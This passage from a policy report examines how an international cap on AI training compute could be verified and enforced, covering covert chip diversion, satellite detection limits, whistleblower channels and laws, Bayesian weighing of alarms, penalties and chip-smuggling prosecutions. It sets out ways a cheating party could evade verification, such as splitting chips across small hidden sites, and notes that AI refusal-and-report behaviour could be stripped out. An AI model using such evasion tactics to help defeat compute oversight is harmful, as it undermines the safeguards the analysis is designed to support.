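A verifier can't avoid these problems by subtracting a country's declared computing power from an estimate of its total, because such estimates are far too rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China, including chips it rents abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is 3,000 times the size of the diversion in the running example.

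### What AI 2040 assumes about covert projects

In a supplement to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project supposes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts, and that both China's effort and American enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 0.1% figure mentioned earlier, in connection with slower links between racks, is the optimistic end of this interval.

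The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips tracked under the agreement at 98.5%, which leaves slightly more untracked than the pessimistic end of the interval. One branch of the story assumes a smaller covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

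These figures for what China could divert don't account for the chance that someone discovers the project once it is running. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 MW. Keeping every site below 10 MW would require more than 50 sites, each with its own staff, deliveries and electricity supply. The scenario estimates that the United States would very probably detect a project of that size, but with less confidence than it has in its other safeguards. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

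The danger from such a project depends on what everyone else is doing. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the computing power for AI research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, the covert project would advance about 60 times more slowly than open competitors and could not compete with them. But if an agreement stopped everyone else, even slow progress would put the covert project ahead.

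### Looking for 1,000 chips, or fewer

The building housing the 1,000 hidden chips would probably have cooling equipment like a hotel's and use about as much electricity as a cold-storage warehouse. A satellite search might produce a long list of similar buildings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues obliges a country to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspecting 1,000 such buildings in one country would take 50 years. Purchase records or an insider would be more likely to provide an address, which satellite images could then help confirm. Nobody has measured the probability that all these methods together would find a site of this size within a month.

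The verifier may have more than a month or much less, depending on the cap. The next table uses the same chip speed and utilisation as the running example.

| Size of hidden site | Detectable if not concealed? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
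| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Satellites are well suited to finding sites that could exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a few years, because such sites are large enough to see unless somebody has gone to great lengths to hide them. They are little help with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a container with 100 chips could exceed in less than a year with no visible sign of what is inside.

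The problem gets worse if the cap has to fall as algorithms improve. At 10²³ FLOP, a hidden site would need only 100 chips, instead of 1,000, to break the cap in 29 days. More efficient chips have a similar effect, because sites are detected by their heat. If a new chip did twice as many operations per watt, the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier succeeded would power 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Training that works across several sites would let a cheat divide 1,000 chips among ten containers, none of them identifiable from outside. This helps only if the slow links between the containers don't delay training too much. If they made it ten times slower, ten containers would be no faster than one. Using ten containers would also give investigators ten leases and ten sets of deliveries to find.

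Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the hardest of the verifier's three problems, but they do not conclude that most research should go into detection, since progress may be easier on the other two. They suggest studying whether new combinations of methods could find smaller sites, and how much restrictions such as research bans could slow the fall in computing power needed for a dangerous model.

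## Whistleblowers and their protection

A building with 1,000 AI chips in it may look like a cold store from outside, and a satellite search might never find it. Anyone who leased the building, ordered or connected the servers, or started the training run could give the verifier its address. Asking them requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle reveal any kind of violation, but it is unclear how reliably they would do so.

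### What insiders know

Instruments can show that chips are training a model, but not why. Under a cap on the share of computing time, whether the work is legal may depend on its purpose, which an engineer who attended the planning meetings knows. An insider can also tell the verifier whether 1,000 chips are missing because of a clerical error or on purpose.

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about different violations. Their list, applied to the running example, looks roughly like this.

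| What happens to the 1,000 chips | Who would probably know | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator removes them from the declared site | Technicians, drivers, staff who keep the chip ledger | That "scrapped" chips still work, and where they went |
| They stay in place and do forbidden training | Researchers on the project, managers who allocate the chips | The purpose of the run, and which log entries are false |
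| They run at a hidden site | Builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, finance and legal staff | The address, and who paid for it |

The executives or officials who ordered the diversion would know about it in every case. Forbidden training at a declared site probably needs the fewest accomplices, because nobody has to move or buy anything.

Defeating one of the other verification measures usually means involving more people who could report it. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that changing an existing chip design normally requires several layers of approval, and that many people at the manufacturer would know about it. Few people have the skills to attack a chip's security features. Another interviewee put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to offer most of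 them a way to report.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose *n* people know about a violation and each has a chance *q* of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 200 insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 18%. The result depends heavily on the chance that each insider reports, and nobody knows what that is for a compute cap.

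The forbidden run in the running example lasts only 29 days, so a year is also too long to wait. Over those 29 days, the two figures fall to 15% and 1.6%. Insiders are more likely to expose a project that lasts for years, or one whose preparations began long before the chips were switched on.

A project this small may involve fewer than 200 insiders. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many people, such as data centre staff and suppliers, but all three projects were much larger than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If 20 people could manage the diverted chips, the chance of a report within a year would be only 18%, even if each person had a 1% chance of reporting. The number of people needed could fall further as AI takes over engineering work. Baker and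 colleagues suggest that the parties could require AI systems that do this work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A cheating party could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it could themselves become whistleblowers.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the formula. Colleagues share the same employer, and often the same fears. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each of the 200 insiders has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report is

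0.5 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) ≈ 49%

instead of 87%. A single dismissal that everyone hears about could have this effect.

The operator also chooses who learns the secret. If it picks 20 loyal people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that any of them reports is only about 2%. It can divide the work so that most workers don't realise they are seeing a violation. An electrician who connects 125 servers has nothing to report unless he knows that the operator declared the room empty. A whistleblower programme therefore has to give workers information, such as what the operator has declared, as well as receive their reports.

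### How a report reaches the verifier

Suppose an engineer at the declared site in the running example discovers that 125 servers listed as serving customers are training a model. The engineer first has to contact the verifier without alerting the operator. An anonymous internet connection may be enough if nobody is watching the engineer, but it doesn't protect against a camera above the desk or spyware on the computer. Baker and colleagues consider it safer to visit a building that the verifier secures. If many employees go there regularly and all stay for the same length of time, the operator can't tell from the visits who reported something.

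The verifier then has to confirm that the engineer works at the site while recording as little as possible about who the engineer is. One officer could check a staff pass, issue a case number and keep the name out of the file. For online reports, the engineer could use a ring signature, which proves cryptographically that someone on a list signed a message without revealing who. This hides the engineer well on a list of 500 colleagues but poorly on a list of five, and it can't help if the report contains something that only one person knew.

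The verifier then checks the report, which is useful if it includes facts the verifier can test, such as rack numbers, the date the run began, or the run's label in the job log. Baker and colleagues would also let employees compare the operator's declarations with what they know from their own work. The operator loads the relevant declarations onto a computer in a jointly guarded room. The employee reads them while representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen, so the verifier doesn't learn the operator's secrets and the operator doesn't learn which entry made the employee pause. The verifier can use a hash of the files to confirm that they match the declarations made elsewhere.

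If inspectors went straight to the 125 servers, the operator would know that someone had reported them. The verifier can instead check the power readings it already has for those racks and include the racks in the next random inspection. A tip about an undeclared building can't be handled this way and would probably require a challenge inspection.

The case number lets the engineer add details later or report a threat. It also lets the verifier ask questions, since a first report is often incomplete. All of this has to happen fast. A proposed American scheme for reports of chip smuggling would allow up to 60 days between a credible tip and a formal investigation, and European authorities normally have three months to give feedback. The forbidden run would be over by then, so under a low cap the verifier would need to make its first checks within days.

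### When a company cheats its own government

The law can protect employees who report their company for breaking a cap that its government wants to enforce. As of early December 2026, that protection is uneven.

| Law or bill | Status | Who can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees, with wider protection for those who manage risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with power to act |
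| EU AI Act with the whistleblower directive | In force together since August 2026 | Staff, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | The company, national authorities, EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | The US Senate passed it in May 2026, but it is not yet law | Most people with original information | US Commerce Department |

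The California Legislature's *SB 53* bars developers from using contracts to silence the staff it covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects all employees who report a breach of the law itself, but only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear who belongs to that second group. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the group and weakening its safeguards.

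Large developers must also offer those employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on the status of their case. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, except for any who are accused of wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. These protections would do little to reassure an engineer who suspected the whole management.

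SB 53 was not written for a compute cap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to qualify because public models have used more. But if companies had to report their computing time in their SB 53 safety frameworks, as Dean and Larsen propose, a false figure could break the law, and any employee may report such a breach. California's general labour law also protects employees who tell a government agency about breaches of state or federal law, so it would protect those who reported breaches of a cap enacted by Congress.

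European law comes closer to what a cap needs, because the AI Act contains a threshold for computing power. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. An employee in the EU who revealed an undeclared run of that size should therefore be protected. The directive puts the burden of proof on the employer in a retaliation case, and it protects public disclosure if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. However, the forbidden run in this report's example is only a tenth of the European threshold. The AI Act also excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and the directive does not cover classified information.

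The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators expected to publish the final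 text in December.

The Act's usefulness would depend on the legal form of the cap. If Congress wrote the cap into federal law, the Act would clearly protect an employee who reported a breach. If the cap were only an agreement between companies, the employee might have to show that the breach was dangerous and that the company had not responded appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to drop the second requirement, because an employer could cite almost any response as a defence.

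The bill has other gaps that would affect a cap. It leaves out staff of outside evaluation organisations, who have no employment contract with the AI company. The auditors who check a company's computing accounts could easily be in the same position. The bill also doesn't mention visas, although an employee who depends on an employer to stay in the country could lose more than a salary.

Companies can also use shares to put pressure on employees. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back shares, and they would add a sentence prohibiting it. They also point out that unenforceable secrecy agreements still deter employees, who don't know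 that no court would enforce them. American securities rules already prohibit companies from imposing such agreements, even if no one stays silent as a result.

A more basic gap is that none of these schemes lists an international verifier among the permitted recipients of a report. An American engineer who took evidence to a joint inspectorate with Chinese members would be giving company secrets to foreigners, and could be fired or even prosecuted. The law implementing a cap would have to make such reports legal.

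### Paying for tips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The US Senate approved it on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The fines would also pay for running the programme.

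These sums could be large. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, notes that the Commerce Department can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. If the 1,000 chips in the running example were an illegal export worth $31 million, the fine could reach $62 million and the reward could be $6 million to $19 million, which would compensate most engineers for a ruined career.

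The model is the whistleblower reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. Three insiders at the brokerage Merrill Lynch shared $83 million in rewards for a single case. Grunewald says that the programme's effect on lawbreaking is understudied, but that existing research suggests it has reduced fraud in financial reporting.

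Grunewald thinks people would rarely profit from staging a violation to claim the reward, because the violator's fine is always larger than the whistleblower's share. An employee could still lead an employer into a violation and then report it, but Grunewald found no case of this in comparable programmes. A better objection to rewards is that many chip smugglers are small resellers abroad, and the informant gets nothing if the United States can't collect a fine from them.

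The same problem would be worse under a compute cap. A treaty verifier may have no power to fine anyone, and a government that ordered a violation will not reward the person who exposed it, so the parties would have to put the reward money into a fund in advance. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that someone else can confirm.

### When the state itself cheats

Employment law does little to protect an engineer whose own government ordered the diversion. That government controls the police and the courts, and the engineer may be unable to make a private phone call. Baker and colleagues try to design a reporting channel that would work even under these conditions.

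Under this proposal, the verifier would secure a small building near the operator's offices, and the operator would have to send relevant employees there at regular intervals. Each employee would talk to the verifier alone. Because attendance is required, it wouldn't be a sign of disloyalty, and all visits would be the same length so that the operator couldn't tell who had more to say. If 500 people at the example site each came for 20 minutes a month, the interviews would take about 170 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time interviewer. Interviewing everyone in the supply chain this way would be impractical, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

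A cheating state might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors against publication records and social media, ask questions that only someone in that job could answer, and assess whether the number of staff is plausible for the work. Any impostor could also reveal the deception.

Interviews can expose a violation even if no interviewee wants to report it. The verifier might ask five technicians separately what happened to last month's broken servers. It is hard for five people to agree in advance on a false answer to every question, though well-prepared accomplices might manage it. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

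A formal right to private interviews may achieve little, as Iraq showed. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqis without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many scientists at first refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so their refusal was not evidence of any. People may refuse to speak because they are afraid of their government.

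Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a further incentive. It would have to cover the whistleblower's family, who could otherwise be taken hostage. It helps only people who can leave the country, and staff on a secret project may not be allowed to travel. Their nearest refuge would be a building that the verifier secures inside the country. Whether they could leave it safely would depend on the host country's obligations under the treaty.

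Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which interviews and whistleblowers would help to police a ban on research towards superintelligence. Such research leaves much less physical evidence than a training run. Whistleblowers would also help intelligence agencies and the police to locate existing chips. The agreement supports independent efforts by the United States and China to check on each other.

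A Chinese engineer who tells an American agency about a hidden site is a spy under Chinese law, and an American who tells China is likewise a spy under American law. If both governments agree to let their citizens report to a common verifier, the same disclosure becomes legal. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, proposed something similar for nuclear disarmament. He wanted a treaty to require every state to make reporting violations a right and a duty of its citizens.

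A treaty could specifically require operators to admit interviewers, let employees meet them alone and not harm those employees afterwards. An operator that blocked the visits would then break the agreement even if nobody revealed what it was hiding, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating such a refusal as a violation in itself. But they don't claim that any of these measures would defeat a determined state. Such a state could share the secret with only a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and the verifier might then hear nothing.

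### Vanunu and Curveball

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. American inspectors had visited the centre in the 1960s without finding its underground plutonium plant, because the Israelis had hidden the way down to it. Vanunu photographed the plant, and in October 1986 *The Sunday Times* published his account after nuclear scientists had questioned him and studied his photographs. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no inspection agency had the right to investigate his claims.

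The case also gives a very rough estimate of *q* in a secretive state. According to *The Sunday Times*, about 150 people had access to the plant, which had run for some 20 years. One public disclosure in 3,000 person-years is a rate of about 0.03% per person per year. At that rate, there would be a 6% chance that at least one of 200 insiders reported within a year. Because the estimate rests on a single event, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 31%, which is still far below 87%. Other insiders may also have told foreign intelligence services in secret.

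Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on his story but gave American officers almost no opportunity to question him. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council as part of the case for war. The factories did not exist. In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had lied because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

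Satellite images could have exposed him before the war. He had described lorries driving in and out of a particular building, but the images showed a wall in the way. A presidential commission found in 2005 that American analysts had set this evidence aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. They had also received almost 100 reports, which looked like a great deal of evidence but were all based on his claims.

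Both men were technically trained and had strong political motives, so a verifier could not have used background or motive to decide which one to believe. But only Vanunu brought photographs that independent experts could examine. In the running example, a list of 125 server numbers would help a verifier more than the whistleblower's apparent sincerity.

Curveball also shows a risk in offering asylum. Someone who wants to leave a country has a reason to invent a violation there, but refusing protection until the story is confirmed might leave an honest source in danger. A verifier could offer temporary shelter at once and reserve permanent residence and any reward for people whose reports prove true.

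### False reports and trade secrets

A resentful employee might make a false report, or a rival might make one to have inspectors disrupt a competitor. Honest mistakes would be more common. If one employee in 5,000 sent in a mistaken report each year, 100 operators with 5,000 staff each would produce about two a week. The verifier could handle that many if it started with a quick check of records it already held.

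The SEC's programme discourages false reports by requiring whistleblowers to swear that their information is true and banning people who file frivolous ones. Sworn statements would be risky in a country where the state itself is the violator, because they leave a document with the whistleblower's name on it. Penalties for false reports should apply only to deliberate lies, so that an electrician who wrongly suspects a hidden training run isn't punished for reporting it.

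Operators will worry that staff might hand over model weights or research methods along with evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree in advance what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe the violation in general terms and advise the verifier where to look, but they could not copy models, data or code outside a protected system. The engineer in the running example could identify the 125 servers without revealing anything about the model on them.

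Two existing laws take a similar approach, though neither was written for an inspectorate run jointly with a rival state. The EU directive treats a report that meets its conditions as lawful even if it contains trade secrets. A 2016 American law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

After a verifier interviews employees in private, the operator could ask them what the verifier wanted to know. Baker and colleagues see this as a safeguard against overreach by the verifier, because it would reveal any attempt to extract secrets. But it would also give the operator an excuse to interrogate everyone who was interviewed, so the agreement would have to limit the operator to asking what the verifier asked and forbid any questions about the employees' answers.

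## Weighing the evidence and punishing violations

A count that comes up short, an odd electrical current reading or a tip from an engineer gives the verifier reason to suspect a violation. Punishing the operator requires a finding, which is a formal judgement, based on such signals, that a party broke the cap. Most single signals have innocent explanations, so a finding usually needs several, and the same error must not be able to explain them all.

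### Six layers of evidence

Each of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose is meant to work without help from the others.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Could reveal the most about what a chip did | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | Engineers still have to develop and test the equipment |
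| Power meters and other sensors | Some versions fit existing chips | Technical problems remain, and checking the work needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Other states can't easily check the results |

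If four independent layers each catch half of all violations, together they catch about 94%, because the chance that all four miss a given violation is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

That gain depends on the layers missing violations independently of one another. If the same half of violations escaped every layer, four layers would catch 50%, no more than one does. Real layers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose 30% of violations exploit a weakness that all four layers share, and each layer has an independent 71% chance of catching each remaining violation. Each layer still catches about half of all violations, but the four together catch only about 70%.

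Verification methods often share weaknesses. Location checks and licences both depend on the chip registry, so neither reveals an unregistered chip. Taps and power meters both depend on inspectors having traced every cable. A government that has frightened its engineers can silence both whistleblowers and interviewees. Reports can also look independent when they share a source, as did the hundred or so that came from Curveball.

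The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve considerably. An early agreement would therefore depend on the layers most exposed to intimidation, though satellites and intercepted messages would give intelligence agencies some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's courage.

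Even independent layers help only against the violations they cover. Suppose four layers cover forbidden training at declared sites but only one covers hidden buildings. A careful cheater will choose a hidden building and face a 50% risk of detection instead of 94%. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is roughly as good as its coverage of the easiest way to cheat. A cheater could also combine methods, with 500 chips in a hidden building and 500 doing forbidden work at the declared site, so that neither group is large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, such as by setting the threshold for each search at half the size of the violation that matters.

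### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that in any month 1% of declared sites are breaking the cap. A monitor raises an alarm at 90% of the sites that cheat and at 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 sites, 100 are cheating and 90 of them set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 honest sites, 495 set it off too. The chance that a site with an alarm is really cheating is

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Most alarms are false even though the monitor is fairly good, because honest sites are so much more common. Now suppose a second, independent monitor has the same error rates. It would raise an alarm at 81 of the 90 cheating sites and at about 25 of the 495 honest ones:

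81 ÷ (81 + 25) ≈ 77%

If the second monitor raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 2%. The verifier should therefore record checks that find nothing as carefully as those that find something.

The second alarm adds much less evidence if something innocent, such as new software, could have set off both the current sensor and the power meter. If 80% of the compliant sites that triggered the first monitor also triggered the second, the probability of a violation after two alarms would be only 17%.

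The calculation also needs a starting estimate of how common cheating is, which no instrument provides. The next table uses the same error rates and changes only this estimate.

| Sites assumed to be cheating | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Two governments could accept the same monitoring data and still disagree about whether a site is cheating, because they start with different estimates of how common cheating is. If a Chinese site set off two alarms, an American official who thinks one Chinese site in ten is cheating would consider that close to proof, while a Chinese official who thinks only one in a thousand is cheating would consider the site probably innocent.

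### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

A 15% probability is too low for a penalty, but it's high enough for a question. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly costly steps:

1. The verifier asks the operator for an explanation.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or team more closely, for example by sampling more chips there.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Ultimately, this could mean reading the operator's code.
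4. It demands that some or all of the operator's chips be switched off during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty.

A narrow pause can be worthwhile on quite weak evidence. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, pausing the 1,000 suspect chips in the running example for five days would cost $240,000. If there is a 15% chance that the chips are doing forbidden work, the pause is justified when stopping a violation is worth more than $1.6 million. Pausing the whole site would cost $24 million, so stopping a violation would have to be worth more than $160 million. Because a verifier could abuse the power to pause chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action built into the verification equipment.

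The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for the earlier steps. A party under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. This procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the treaty's Executive Council immediately agrees to a challenge inspection, inspectors could enter the site about six days after the complaint. A complaint in the first week of the 29-day forbidden run would leave time to stop it, but one in the last week might not.

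Partial penalties are the most controversial step. They are meant to deter a party from committing many small violations, each difficult to prove. Suppose a party diverts 100 chips on ten separate occasions, and the evidence supports only 60% confidence in each diversion. A rule that requires 95% confidence would punish none of them. Imposing 60% of the full penalty each time would remove the advantage of splitting up the violation. But it would also punish innocent operators in 40% of such cases, so it suits fines and withheld benefits better than prison sentences.

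The verifier also has to work out who was responsible. If a customer rented the 1,000 chips from a cloud company, the company may not have known what they were for. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice a violation before an international body does. A company that reports its customer is probably innocent, and one that stays silent may be an accomplice. Inferring complicity from a government's silence is risky when the violation is small, because a government could easily overlook a 1 MW building.

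### Who decides

The agreement imagined in AI 2040 would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether it was enough. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of an agreement. The plan describes in detail how the governments would see all use of computing power and how each could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed, but it contains almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before that point.

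In an example the essay takes from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators consider the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban. According to the essay, an agreement is meant to limit what the parties can fight over, as is the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. The essay predicts that without such a procedure, governments will hesitate to expose their economies to a rival.

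One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Even without a better design, the author argued, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. The comparison with the World Trade Organization also supports formal procedures less than it seems to, because the organization's highest tribunal stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

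Procedures can't stop officials from explaining evidence away, either. In several of the failure scenarios in AI 2040's appendix, the monitoring works but the people in charge don't act on it. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders underestimate the risks of projects they want to succeed. An official who wants to avoid a confrontation can lower the estimated probability of cheating from 77% to 24% without disputing any measurement, just by assuming that cheating is ten times rarer to begin with.

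The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how long such a dispute can last. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two countries had a standing commission for disputes over compliance, and nobody doubted that the radar existed, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989.

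A compute cap should cause fewer disputes over interpretation than a ban on dangerous research, because 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to define than an unsafe method. The parties could agree in advance on the starting estimate of the probability of a violation, the error rates, and the probability that triggers each step. Two independent alarms might automatically lead to an inspection. A technical body could publish its findings and leave punishment to governments, which could still ignore the findings but would have to do so openly. Nuclear inspection divides the work this way, with the IAEA mainly referring apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council.

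### When cheating stops being worthwhile

Whether the threat of punishment deters a violation depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the violator is caught and punished, *G* the gain from an undetected violation, and *L* the loss if caught. Assume for now that a violator who is caught keeps none of the gain. Cheating then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and honesty is the better choice, when

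p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the forbidden model in the running example would be worth $100 million to the operator and the penalty is $400 million, deterrence requires a probability of punishment above 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. If the penalty were only $62 million, twice the value of the diverted chips, the probability would have to exceed about 62%.

Deterrence depends on the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, which is lower than the probability of detection. If four layers catch 94% of violations, half of those cases lead to a finding and 40% of findings lead to a penalty, then 19% of violations are penalized, slightly too few to deter this operator.

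Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too. If honest operators have a 5% chance of paying the $400 million penalty, complying has an expected cost of $20 million, and the probability of punishment needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 24%.

The assumption that a violator loses the gain is doubtful for AI, because the operator may have copied the model before inspectors confiscate the chips. If the operator keeps the whole $100 million, the expected penalty alone has to exceed that sum. A $400 million penalty then deters the operator only if the probability of punishment is above 25%, and a $62 million penalty is too small even if punishment is certain. Detecting a training run before it ends is therefore worth much more than detecting it a month later.

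The same formula gives very different results for engineers, companies and states. An engineer might gain a $200,000 bonus and regard prison as equivalent to losing $5 million, so a 4% risk of prison would be enough to offset the bonus. But an engineer who refuses an order may lose their job, and keeping it adds to the gain from obeying.

A company can't lose more than it owns. If the operator rents the chips through a subsidiary with $5 million in assets, the required probability is 95%. The law can prevent this by holding the parent company liable or executives personally liable.

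States are the hardest to deter. A government may believe that a stronger model would give it a lasting military advantage, and might value that advantage at ten times what it would lose from any likely sanctions. Deterring it would then take a 91% chance of punishment. Its leaders may also escape most of the harm that sanctions do to the population. However, part of a state's gain from cheating comes from its fear that a rival is already doing so. Good verification can reduce that fear, so it lowers *G* as well as raising *p*.

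### Criminal law and chip smuggling

Treaties bind states, so each state needs its own laws to punish people and companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to pass penal laws that forbid anyone on its territory, and its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids to states. The resulting law in the United States allows a prison sentence of any number of years, and life imprisonment or the death penalty if the violation kills someone.

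Scher and colleagues include a similar duty for banned AI research in their draft. Each country would have an agency that penalises such research in proportion to its seriousness, and would change its laws where necessary. They also suggest that governments might consider extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. A cap on training runs would need the same kind of duty, with separate offences for hiding chips, falsifying records and running forbidden training. Otherwise an operator could move to the country with the weakest law.

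The closest existing offence is breaking export controls on chips. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutions so far have had mixed results.

- In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department said the scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the price in the running example, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. The maximum sentence for the owner was ten years.
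- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allege that 400 A100s arrived and that agents stopped two later shipments. The 400 chips are equivalent to about 125 H100s, which would need around eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.
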